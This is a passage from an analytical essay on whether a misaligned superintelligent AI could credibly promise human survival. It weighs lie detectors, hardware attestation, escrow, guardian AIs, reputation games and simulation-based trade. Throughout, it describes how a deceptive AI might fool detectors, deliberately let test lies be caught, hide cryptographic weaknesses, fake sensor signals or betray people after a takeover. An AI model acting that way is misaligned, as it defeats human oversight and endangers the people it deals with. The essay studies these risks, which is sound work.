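Inspection may be more useful with weaker systems. People don't need to understand a whole network to learn something from it. They might train a detector on statements they know to be lies, then use it while the AI makes its promise. Even an unreliable detector could change what people ought to do.

Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that the AI is an eliminator, which leaves a 20% chance that it will keep its word. In the promise game they get 60 if they comply and the AI keeps its word, 0 if they comply and it breaks its word, and 20 if they resist. Complying is better only if the chance that the AI keeps its word is above one third, so they should resist. Now suppose they have a detector that wrongly accuses a sincere AI 10% of the time, and the AI passes the test.

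| Share of lies that the detector catches | Chance that an AI that passes is sincere |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 20% |

A detector that catches 80% of lies would be good enough to make complying the better choice. People would still face a 47% chance of death, which is acceptable only because resisting is so bad in this example. For a smaller deal with a weaker AI, in which they kept the power to shut it down, the same detector could be very useful, since a mistake wouldn't be fatal. (Imperfect detection might also give an AI a reason to become trustworthy.)

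Several detectors would help more if they made different mistakes. If an eliminator had a 20% chance of fooling each of three independent detectors, it would fool all of them less than 1% of the time. But an AI that had learned to disguise its intentions might well fool all three in the same way.

The share of lies that a detector catches is also likely to fall as AIs become more capable. If it falls to 10%, the detector flags honest and dishonest AIs equally often, so passing the test is no evidence of honesty. People can measure the share for a weak model by getting it to lie about things they can check. A stronger model might recognise these exercises and deliberately let the detector catch its lies, so that people would trust the detector when the model later lied about sparing them.

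## Could locks, escrow or a trusted third party enforce the promise?

A house buyer who distrusts the seller can pay the money to an escrow agent, who passes it on once the deed has changed hands. Nobody has to find out whether the seller is honest, because the agent can confirm the transfer and neither party can take the money by force. If a similar arrangement could hold an AI to its promise, people could examine the device or agent that enforces it and worry less about what the AI intends.

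### Checking what a computer ran

*Hardware attestation* lets someone check remotely which program a computer has started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the steps. The program runs in a protected area of a chip, which even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program's initial code and settings that changes completely if a single bit is altered. The checker sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The chip then signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key, and its manufacturer vouches for the key. If the signature is valid and both the number and the fingerprint match what the checker expects, a genuine chip has launched the approved program.

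Nvidia's Blackwell chips already extend the protected area to the processors that run AI models and encrypt the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it will do later. If the program is a neural network, people still have to work out its intentions. Attestation also doesn't reveal anything about machines that people don't know exist. It mainly protects customers who rent a computer against someone else's software, not against someone who can open the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that manufacturers have given up resistance to physical attack for speed, so customers must also trust whoever guards the building. In the example, the AI guards the building, and if it extracted a chip's signing key, it could sign a report about any program it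 chose.

A *zero-knowledge proof* of computation relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. This works because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. A checker can test a claimed answer by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes only about 3n² multiplications. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, so it passes forty such tests less than once in a trillion attempts. Neural networks consist largely of these table multiplications. Proof systems for neural networks use more elaborate random tests and also hide the network's numbers from the checker.

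Such a proof shows that a specific model produced a specific output from a specific input. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that researchers have built working versions for small models, but that the largest models still require a prohibitive amount of computation. One system in the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) takes 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, or three and a half days for a 2,000-token answer. *DiFR* (2025) estimates 18 days for an older system and a slightly larger model. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, even the faster system would need more than a year for an answer of the same length from a model with a trillion parameters.

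Better methods will reduce the computation these proofs require, and an AI that badly wanted people's trust might be willing to do it. But each proof covers only one answer to one input, so an AI could prove that a gentle, well-tested model wrote its peace offer and still use a different model to command the drones.

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. When the ledger shows that a condition is met, the program moves money without a court's involvement. An AI might deposit a large sum in one and have it pay everyone a monthly income. A reply to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that an AI could also use a blockchain to commit itself to running a particular neural network.

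The ledger can show that a payment went out, but it contains no direct evidence of whether the recipient is alive. Somebody has to report that, and the AI could falsify the reports. The contract also controls only what is on the ledger, so it can withhold coins from an AI that breaks its word but not physical assets such as a power station. Its terms are secure only while no one controls most of the computers that maintain the ledger, and an AI that had taken over might control them.

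### Locks that an AI can break

All three devices depend on cryptography, and AIs have recently found weaknesses in some of it. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

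In their statement, the companies don't name an algorithm, and they are not publishing their methods or exact dates. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American standards agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but also saw no immediate threat (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

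Outsiders can only guess which methods are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, examined the methods listed in advice that the US National Security Agency had issued three days before the statement. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Such curves secure most ordinary internet connections, and Bitcoin's signatures use a curve of that size. The older RSA method wasn't on the agency's list, but the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that RSA was affected too. Tsai (2026) reproduces his post in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

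This shows that a lock can be weak from the start without its makers knowing, and that an AI may be the first to find the weakness, though it doesn't show that AIs can break every lock. In this case the companies were testing their models for this ability and reported the results to the government. An eliminator that found such a weakness by itself would have good reason to accept the lock and hide what it had found.

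Newer cryptographic methods may not be safe either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The researchers found the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview. It affected no system in use, so in this case people learned of the weakness before they depended on HAWK.

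People can replace a broken lock for as long as they run their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs by mid-2027. Attested chips take longer because some of their cryptography is built into the hardware, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that replacing it means replacing the chip. After a surrender, though, the AI would own the chips. A lock that secures a promise of survival would also have to withstand every attack that anyone ever invents, rather than just two years of attacks, as for a two-year contract.

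### Locks that an AI can build

People might rely on chips that the AI had designed or manufactured, and inspecting them might not reveal sabotage. *If you can't trust then verify* mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the concentration of certain atoms in it. The circuit's layout stayed the same, so ordinary optical inspection would have missed the change. In decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust.

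The same post explains a scheme, drafted by Naci Cankaya for rival countries, that doesn't need one. Each side brings its own computers, and only light passes between them. Everything leaving a data centre goes through a glass splitter with no electronics, which gives each side a copy. The inspectors' computer may send home only a hash of each output. The inspectors later choose some outputs to audit, and their machine reruns those calculations in a sealed room to check that the results match and the calculations break no rules.

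If a fraction p of the outputs broke the rules, n random audits would miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). That probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean audits, inspectors can be 95% confident that violations make up less than 3/n of outputs. After ten thousand clean audits, the limit is 0.03%.

The scheme would be an excellent check on a country that wanted to train a forbidden model, because training takes an enormous number of calculations. It would be much weaker protection against an AI that could kill people with a single message. If a data centre produced a billion outputs a day, 0.03% of them would be 300,000. The scheme also doesn't cover data centres that inspectors have never found.

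Inspection also doesn't enforce a promise by itself. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors could detect a breach, but each country was deterred largely by how the other could respond.

### Devices that act on their own

A device that responds automatically could supply the reply. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses Soviet control systems that could apparently launch a nuclear counterattack on sensor readings alone, with minimal human involvement. An enemy can understand a simple machine without understanding the people who own it, so the threat doesn't depend on anyone's nerve. (The Soviet government hardly mentioned the system to outsiders, which wasted much of its value as a deterrent.)

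This works for a threat because the machine needs only a trigger and one destructive act. To enforce a promise of survival, a machine would have to recognise every act that would kill people, by any means and at any time, and no simple machine could do that.

If the AI instead wired its data centres to explode when a billion people's pulse monitors stopped signalling, it could still fake the signals or move its most important machines elsewhere first.

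Simple devices also make mistakes. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic device would have no one to make that judgment. It would also have to run forever, whereas a threat may need to last only until a crisis ends. If the chance of a false alarm were 0.1% each year, the chance of the device going off by mistake would be about 1% over ten years, 26% over 300 years and 63% over a thousand.

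Promises have an advantage over threats because the other side wants them to be believable. A kidnapper, to use an example from the same post on AI commitments, could hardly hire a lawyer to write a contract binding him to kill his hostages. But people who wanted to live would gladly help an AI prove that it meant to spare them, even if this took an elaborate institution.

### A third AI as guardian

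In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how two superintelligences could build a third that both trust to carry out their deal. The two would supervise its construction together, then hand it power in small portions until it could carry out the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two rulers who seal an alliance by marrying and having a child, except that the AIs could design the child together and understand it in detail.

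Handing over power in small portions limits what either builder can lose. Suppose each starts with 100 units of power and they take turns giving one unit to the third AI. If one stops, the other is at most one unit worse off. Once each has given 34, the third AI has 68 and each builder has 66, so it can overrule either of them alone. They could also program it to act for whichever builder kept handing over power if the other stopped.

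*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a milder version, an arbitrator that judges whether AIs mean what they promise but doesn't punish them. If several AIs of similar ability build it together, none can easily slip in a bias without the others noticing. But the arbitrator might have to be vastly more capable than the AIs it judges. Human brains are far larger than a salamander's, yet no human could predict what a salamander would do next from a snapshot of its brain. The arbitrator would also have to become more capable as the AIs did, and it would be worth running only if the deals it made possible were worth more than the resources it used.

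If people were one of the builders, they would lack the protection of similar ability, since the AI would understand the design far better than they did and could bias it without their noticing. They might ask another AI to check the design. The post describes chains of trust, in which A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their long history, so A and C can deal through B. People might likewise trust a weaker model that they had trained and tested themselves, and let it vouch for the guardian. But a weaker model could be fooled too, or could side with the AI it was meant to check.

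A more basic difficulty is that if people could build or recognise a second superintelligence that would reliably protect them, they would already have solved the problem that made the first AI dangerous. They could then put the second one in charge, and the first AI's promise would hardly matter.

A guardian strong enough to stop the AI could also do anything to people that the AI could have done. People would need a guarantee of the guardian's restraint too, and adding another AI to provide it would raise the same problem. Giving the guardian power gradually doesn't help, because once it is stronger than people it can take the rest. Several guardians could watch one another, but only as long as they didn't collude.

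People might do better as beneficiaries of a deal between AIs. If one of two evenly matched AIs wanted humans to survive, it could insist on that as a term, and a third AI would enforce it. The promise would then bind the AI that didn't care about people. But people couldn't understand the agreement or the AI enforcing it well enough to know this, so the promise wouldn't convince them.

### When humans are the ones promising

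Much of the practical thinking about enforcement concerns the opposite problem of how people could make believable promises to AIs. An AI can't sue a company that cheats it, though Salib and Goldstein would give it that right. *Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025) proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of misaligned AIs. A company would pay into the foundation in return for an AI's help, so the AI would mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company.

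In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, the AI names several people it trusts, ideally in different countries, and the company signs an ordinary contract with each. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company. In return, the company agrees to pay that person if the AI turns out to have behaved well and would spend the money acceptably. The person can sue if the company doesn't pay. Each person also promises the AI to spend the money as it asks, but no court would enforce that promise. In the discussion that followed, one participant had come to think that most of the credibility would come from those people's character rather than from legal or cryptographic devices. Another pointed out that a company might fake everything the AI sees, including the contract.

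Later proposals aim to require less trust. An AI might reveal a flaw it had hidden in some software, and people could check it and pay the AI the same day. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small test of whether offers like this change what a model does. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, along with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. However, offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to take its objections directly to Fish.

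Quick, checkable deals would also work in the other direction. An AI could deliver a medicine before people gave it anything, much as Thompson's AI pays for its zinc in advance. But human survival would depend on the AI restraining itself indefinitely, and it can't deliver that restraint in advance or put it in escrow as it could money.

Trustees and contracts would work less well for an AI's promise to humans. They can protect an AI from a company because the government backing them is stronger than the company. After a surrender, nobody would be stronger than the AI, so it could ignore the trustees or replace them.

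Redwood Research also suggests that people can make up for an AI's doubts by offering it more. Likewise, an AI could offer people more to make up for theirs. In the promise game, people need a chance above one third that the AI will keep its word. If it promised them a life worth 200 instead of 60, a chance above one tenth would be enough. But an eliminator loses nothing by promising more, since it doesn't intend to keep the promise, so people who accepted a lower chance because the offer was generous would be easier to deceive.

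People and the AI could instead try to replace a single promise of survival with a series of short deals, such as another month of peace for another month's supply of chips. Each side could see every month whether the other had delivered, and people could stop the shipments after a breach if they were still able to. This arrangement could last only while the AI needed the chips and people controlled the factories.

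## Would the AI keep its word to protect its reputation with other agents?

When two parties make a new deal every month, each has a reason to keep its word because it expects to deal with the other again. An AI that no longer needs anything from people has no such reason to keep its word to them, but it may still expect to deal with others, such as a rival AI or an alien civilisation. If they would stop trusting it once it had betrayed humans, its concern for its reputation might protect people who could no longer protect themselves.

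Even selfish players can do better by being honest if they deal with each other repeatedly. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, describes two players who face the same prisoner's dilemma over and over. Each gets 5 in a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 10. Under the "grim strategy", each cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. A cheat gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. An honest player gets 5 in every round, which is worth 5/(1 − δ), where δ is again the player's patience. Honesty does at least as well as cheating if δ is at least 0.5.

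Repeated dealings can keep players honest without lasting forever. If each round has the same small chance of being the last, the players always have the same expected future, and so the same reason to be honest. But if they know which round is the last, cooperation collapses.

### A known last round

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described this collapse in his chain-store paradox. In Rasmusen's version, a chain store has outlets in 20 markets, and a competitor may enter each market in turn. The store can fight a newcomer, which hurts them both, or share the market. Fighting the first newcomer seems sensible if it scares off the next 19.

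In the twentieth market, though, there are no competitors left to deter, so the store shares. The competitors know this, so a fight in the nineteenth market would deter no one, and the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market, so the store never fights. In a prisoner's dilemma with 20 rounds, this reasoning leads both players to defect from the start.

If people knew the date on which an AI would betray them, they would stop cooperating the day before. The AI would expect this and betray them a day earlier, and so on back to the present. In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, people usually cooperate for a good part of the game, even when they know how long it will last. "Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma" (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) explains how this can happen. If others think a player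 might be the kind who always returns cooperation, even a selfish player benefits from acting that way until near the end. An AI that planned to betray people could therefore build the same record as one that would keep its word.

### Ten thousand rounds of good behaviour

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) consider a player who is almost sure that the other player is selfish. There is a small chance that the other player can only play "tit for tat", which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. This gives a selfish player a reason to imitate tit for tat, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish, and both players would defect from then on.

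In the game Kreps and colleagues study, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets *a*, and the cooperator gets *b*. They prove that the selfish player imitates tit for tat as long as more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q* rounds remain.

Suppose *a* is 1.5 and *b* is −1. If *q* is 10%, the limit is 72 rounds from the end, and if *q* is 1%, it is 702. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds, a 1% chance of facing a tit-for-tat player is enough to keep a selfish player cooperating for roughly the first 9,300. Defection may start much later than that, because the proof gives only a cautious limit. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory on human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

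The same proof shows that the partner learns nothing about the other player's type during those rounds, because both types behave identically. A partner who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the other player is the tit-for-tat type still thinks so after 9,000 rounds of perfect cooperation. An eliminator is in the position of the selfish player, so its good record is equally uninformative about what it will do in the last round.

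Cooperation can continue even if the partner isn't fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the partner knows that the player is selfish, but the player isn't sure that the partner knows. The player keeps pretending to be unselfish, and the partner pretends to believe it, because both gain from cooperating. People might knowingly trade with an eliminator in this way if they were confident of getting out before it betrayed them.

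But people would not know when to stop cooperating. The last round comes when the AI can safely do without them, and it will probably know this before they do. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible again if there is even slight doubt that everyone knows the number of rounds. Such doubt might prolong cooperation between people and an AI, but it would also keep people from knowing when the cooperation would end.

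### Does honesty about small things count?

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that even thousands of small promises kept would be weak evidence that the AI would keep a promise of human survival. When stakes rise over time, most agents prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, however they mean to behave later. Once the stakes are high enough for one side to wipe out the others, the AI also has fewer future dealings to protect.

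One commenter on that post disagreed, arguing that if honesty at low stakes impressed nobody, dishonest agents would stop bothering with it, and those who remained honest would then stand out. The two effects should balance at a point where small acts of honesty provide some evidence.

This is a reasonable reply for ordinary traders, who may gain little more from a clean record than they give up to keep it. But an eliminator that expects to gain a planet from being trusted would keep up the imitation even when honesty about chip deliveries has become slightly less impressive. It would stop only if its record had almost no effect on what people did. That is unlikely, since respondents in the survey about China gave weight to a record of restraint.

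The commenter also suggested that agents could settle important matters through many small dealings instead of a few large ones. Two AIs of similar strength might divide a territory one hill at a time, so that neither ever had much to gain from cheating. Human survival is hard to divide in this way, because once the AI is able to kill everyone, it could break its promise on any day and get the full gain at once.

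### When an audience could bind the AI

A good record may be poor evidence, but a betrayal is very informative, because it reveals the type that the AI was hiding. Those who see it may refuse to deal with the AI afterwards, and an AI that expects this has a reason to keep its word. How strong that reason is depends on three things:

- *V*, what the AI stands to gain from future dealings that depend on the audience's trust
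- *p*, the chance that the audience learns of the betrayal
- *g*, how far the audience generalises from humans to itself, from 0 if it sees no connection to 1 if it expects the same treatment

If *G* is what the AI gains by eliminating people, its reputation binds it when

*V* × *p* × *g* > *G*.

In the promise game, *G* is 1. The other numbers here are invented.

| Situation | *V* | *p* | *g* | Expected loss from betrayal | The AI |
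|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | keeps its word |
| The audience has less to offer | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | breaks it |
| The betrayal is easier to hide | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | breaks it |
| The audience thinks humans are a special case | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | breaks it |

Because the factors multiply, one very low value can ruin the protection. But *G* may also be small, since sparing people might delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. An audience with much to offer could then restrain the AI even if it was unlikely to find out and only slightly inclined to generalise. With *V* at 1,000, *p* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.02, the expected loss is again 2.

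The AI can also change these numbers. It could blame the deaths on a natural epidemic, or wait until it no longer needed the audience. The promise lasts only if the condition holds every year, since one year in which it fails is enough for the AI to break its word.

### The broken treaties

European colonists kept making agreements with one another while they broke their treaties with Native American peoples, so any damage they expected to their reputation didn't stop them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the colonists were, from their own point of view, in the last round of a game.

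Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons. European powers were already known to be less than perfectly trustworthy, so they had no spotless reputation to lose, and the penalty for betraying foreigners of another race was evidently too small to matter to them. In terms of the condition, *V* was probably large and the betrayals were not very secret, but *g* was close to zero. A French minister who heard that the British had driven a tribe off its land had little reason to expect them to do the same to France.

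Strong parties don't always behave like this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters, and they attribute much human honesty to instincts that evolution couldn't limit to the cases where honesty pays. An AI might have no such instincts, in which case concern for its reputation would have to be enough to make it keep its word.

There may also be a rational reason for *g* to be low. A mechanic can safely keep buying from a car dealer who is honest only with mechanics, even after hearing that the dealer sold a tourist a broken car. Similarly, an AI might be honest only with those who could detect its lies. In that case, an alien or another AI that could understand its mind would learn from the fate of humans only that humans couldn't understand it.

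### Rivals, copies and factions

Rival AIs on Earth would be best placed to notice if the AI broke its promise to humans, and they might control chips, energy or territory that it wanted. But strong rivals might expect the AI to treat them differently from humans, so the broken promise might not make them trust it less. They might also want the humans' land, in which case the AI could offer them a share instead of worrying about their disapproval.

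Weaker AIs have more reason to identify with humans because, as in Assadi's argument about property, better models may soon overtake them too. They would want to know how the strongest AI treats those who can't fight back. But they also have less to offer, so the audience with the highest *g* may have the lowest *V*.

It is also uncertain what AIs would infer from one another's conduct. The same commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* imagined a society of very different minds that accepted constant lying about small matters as a sign of honesty about large ones. In such a society, killing humans might harm the AI's reputation, have no effect on it, or even improve it.

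Rival AIs might not need reputations to trust each other. If they could read each other's code, or build a third AI to enforce their agreements, they could trade safely with an AI that had betrayed everyone else. And if one AI defeated the rest, it would have no rivals left whose trust it needed.

The AI's reputation with its own copies also gives it little reason to keep its word. Copies that share its goals don't depend on its promises, and they would know in advance about the plan to eliminate people, so they would learn nothing new about the AI when it carried the plan out.

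Copies of the AI that had drifted apart and formed factions might be more useful to humans. Suppose the largest faction had promised a smaller one some of the world's computers. The smaller faction would almost certainly learn if the larger one betrayed humans, and might well doubt the promise it had been given. Yudkowsky and Soares note that history has plenty of people who rose to power and then turned on their backers. But a worried faction could protect itself by keeping control of its own machines, and would then have less reason to care whether the larger one kept its word. Humans would have great difficulty telling whether such factions existed, let alone what they had promised one another.

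### Aliens

An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet another civilisation. Matolcsi (2024) estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were much more common they would already have reached Earth. A patient AI might still care about trade with them, which could be worth more than anything on Earth.

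Aliens would be much less likely to learn of a broken promise. By the time they met the AI, it would have had tens of millions of years to alter the records, and there would be no human witnesses. The aliens would know it could have done this, so they might put little weight on its history, good or bad. If they were advanced enough to examine its mind, they wouldn't need its history.

Aliens could also care about humans for their own sake and pay the AI for them. This would avoid the problem of generalisation, since the payment would depend directly on what had happened to humans. But Soares points out in the comments on Matolcsi's post that the AI could kill everyone, store scans of their brain states and wait to sell copies to the aliens. The buyer might wake the copies and treat them kindly, or might have stranger uses for them. Either way, the AI would have broken a promise to let people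 live on in their own bodies.

### The chance of being in a simulation

Matolcsi's main proposal involves observers the AI can't see. Suppose some civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and comes to control a large part of the universe. That civilisation could then run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, detailed enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.

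Whenever a misaligned AI took over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators would watch what it did. To pass, it would have to prevent the creation of other dangerous AIs, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passed would receive ten planets in the real universe. One that harmed people, or first tried to find out whether its world was real, would get at most a computer to run on.

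An AI that took over our world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests. Let *s* be its estimate of the chance that it is. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability *s* and gives up one planet, the Earth, with probability 1 − *s*. Sparing them is worthwhile if

10*s* > 1 − *s*,

which is true when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi expects the estimate to be much higher, because a successful civilisation could run so many simulations that they outnumbered the real cases.

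The AI has to choose early whether to restrict itself. As it spread through the galaxy, it would become surer that its world was real, since a simulation would be unlikely to include so much space, but by then it would already have built the restriction into its own mind. In a repeated game, a player behaves well until it knows that the last round has come, whereas the AI would have to bind itself before it could know this.

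Matolcsi regards the scheme as a form of *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can't communicate or affect each other each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. Humans give planets to AIs in worlds where humans succeed, and in exchange, AIs that win in other worlds let humans survive by giving them the Earth.

### Soares's objections

Soares doubted that the worlds where humans succeed would have enough resources to trade for human survival in the others. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If humans were 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, the successful branches would have only 1/2⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about one part in 38 billion trillion. Even if humans in those branches traded away all their matter, they would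 struggle to secure a single star for humans in the branches that failed.

Matolcsi and another participant replied that the odds couldn't be that extreme. If one researcher's work lowers the risk of disaster by one part in ten billion, and a single quantum event decades ago decided whether that researcher would be born, then that event shifted the odds trillions of times more than Soares's figure allows. Matolcsi added that the rescuers could have split from us long ago, as long as they are similar enough to have thought of the same scheme.

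Soares agreed that success was much more likely in branches that split off 50 years ago, but thought more distant relatives would have far more doomed civilisations to save. He also thought these relatives couldn't tell which of the many civilisations they could imagine had really existed, so they would waste nearly all their resources on ones that hadn't.

Soares later withdrew this last objection. While the two were working out the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed, Matolcsi persuaded him that the rescuers wouldn't need to reconstruct lost civilisations. They could look for real species in their own part of the universe that were about to launch a misaligned AI, and use those as the tests. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a region would have reason to accept the trade.

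Soares still thinks this amounts to selling humans to aliens, and that aliens who buy on a whim may matter at least as much as those who buy to honour a bargain. He expects a strange future more than a pleasant one. But he conceded that the share of aliens who would act out of obligation is not vanishingly small.

Other agents might make competing offers. Soares imagines an AI in another branch offering to make paperclips on its last two planets if this AI makes staples on its last one. Another commenter suggested that a victorious AI could run simulations that take few resources and in which mercy earned nothing, so that its younger self would feel free to kill. Matolcsi answers that the reward takes most of the resources, not the simulation. People who want to save the Earth may give up ten planets for one, but an AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible would end up with fewer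 if it gave up more than it received.

Soares also argued that the scheme would amount to threatening an AI that cares only about its own experiences, and that sensible agents ignore threats because giving in invites more of them. Matolcsi designed the rewards with this in mind. An AI that refuses still gets a computer to run on, and he wants every AI in the simulations to end up glad it was created.

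The objection that the winners might not hand over the planets is more awkward, because humans would have the same commitment problem as the AI. Once they had survived, they would have no selfish reason to give planets away. One commenter compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend all future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour such a vow if it involved only one part in a hundred million of the money, and that a small number of people could fund the whole scheme. If the AI thought it had a 50% chance of receiving the ten planets, the offer would be worth five planets to it, and *s* would need to be above 1/6, or about 17%, instead of 9%.

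Sparing people might also require the AI to give up more than one planet. Matolcsi estimates that if the AI delayed its expansion by a year, it would lose at most one hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, which is far more than ten planets. The simulators would have to offer the AI enough to make up for the larger loss, and he thinks enough people would contribute.

These replies make the scheme harder to dismiss, but it still depends on how an unfamiliar mind would reason about simulators it had never seen. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might simply prefer the planet in front of it to the simulators' reward. He also expects the scheme to do little to protect people in the AI's way during a takeover. The simulators would reduce the reward for each death, but an AI would accept the reduction if using nuclear weapons improved its chance of winning the whole universe.

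If the argument is sound, it gives an AI a reason to spare people whether or not it has promised to, so people wouldn't have to surrender to benefit from it. They also couldn't learn much by asking the AI whether the argument had persuaded it, because an AI that planned to eliminate people would say yes even if it thought the argument was nonsense.

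## Could an irrevocable grant of resources keep humans safe?

An AI that spared people because of distant rivals or possible simulators might stop sparing them if it changed its mind about those rivals or simulators. People would be safer if the AI had given them something it couldn't take back. For example, it might sign over wealth, withdraw from a territory, or leave them weapons that could hurt it.

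A legal title works because other people will enforce it. If squatters take over a house, the owner can call police who are stronger than the squatters. After a surrender, the AI would be stronger than any police force and would probably run the land registry too. It could give people every company share in the world, then take them all back by editing a database. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* mentions Mir Jafar, a commander who became ruler of Bengal with the East India Company's backing. His title did not stop the Company from soon becoming the real ruler.

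Territory takes more effort to reclaim, since someone has to go there and overcome the inhabitants. But land can also shift the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where no bargain was possible because whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage. An AI would likewise hesitate to give people a region full of chip factories, and any region it gave up gladly would probably be little help to them in a war.

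Weapons don't need an outside enforcer, but they protect people only for as long as they work against the AI.

### Hostages in trade

Rulers once guaranteed their promises by handing over hostages, sometimes their own children. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), which expands a 1983 article, Williamson argues that companies do something similar. In his model, a customer wants a supplier to build a machine that is useful only for that customer's order, and the supplier fears the customer will cancel.

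Suppose the machine costs 15 and making the product costs another 20. By the delivery date, the product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The customer cancels if the product is worth less than the price. To break even, the supplier has to charge 50, so the customer cancels half the time.

Now suppose the customer puts up a deposit of 15, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels. The supplier can then break even at a price of 35. The customer cancels only when the product is worth less than the 20 it costs to make, and the customer's average gain rises from 12.5 to 17. An AI could likewise benefit from binding itself, as the customer does by putting up the deposit.

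Williamson warns that the holder of a hostage may find an excuse to keep it. A king who loves two daughters equally, and only has to show that he is serious, should therefore send the ugly one, because the other court is less tempted to keep her. An AI might similarly offer something that it values but people have no use for, such as the only copy of some data. People would have to be sure that no other copy existed.

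The customer can't easily recover the deposit, because the supplier holds it and the courts would punish theft. Williamson thinks businesses settle most disputes without going to court, but accepts that they can always fall back on the law. After a surrender there would be no such law, so the AI could take back its hostage and then break its promise.

### A crown that Parliament could remove

In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the money, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses such loans to explain why a ruler's concern for reputation is often not enough. A king fighting for survival cares little about future loans. Some rulers also robbed one group of lenders once they had found another. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's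 Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale. An AI that had built robots to replace its human workers would be in a similar position.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament gained firm control of taxation and the right to audit the crown's spending, and the crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the government.

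North and Weingast give two reasons why the crown accepted these limits. Its opponents had dethroned Charles I and James II, so later monarchs had to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament also gave the new king, William III, enough revenue to fight a major war against France. They add that the opposition would probably have failed in the earlier civil war if the English crown had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish crowns did.

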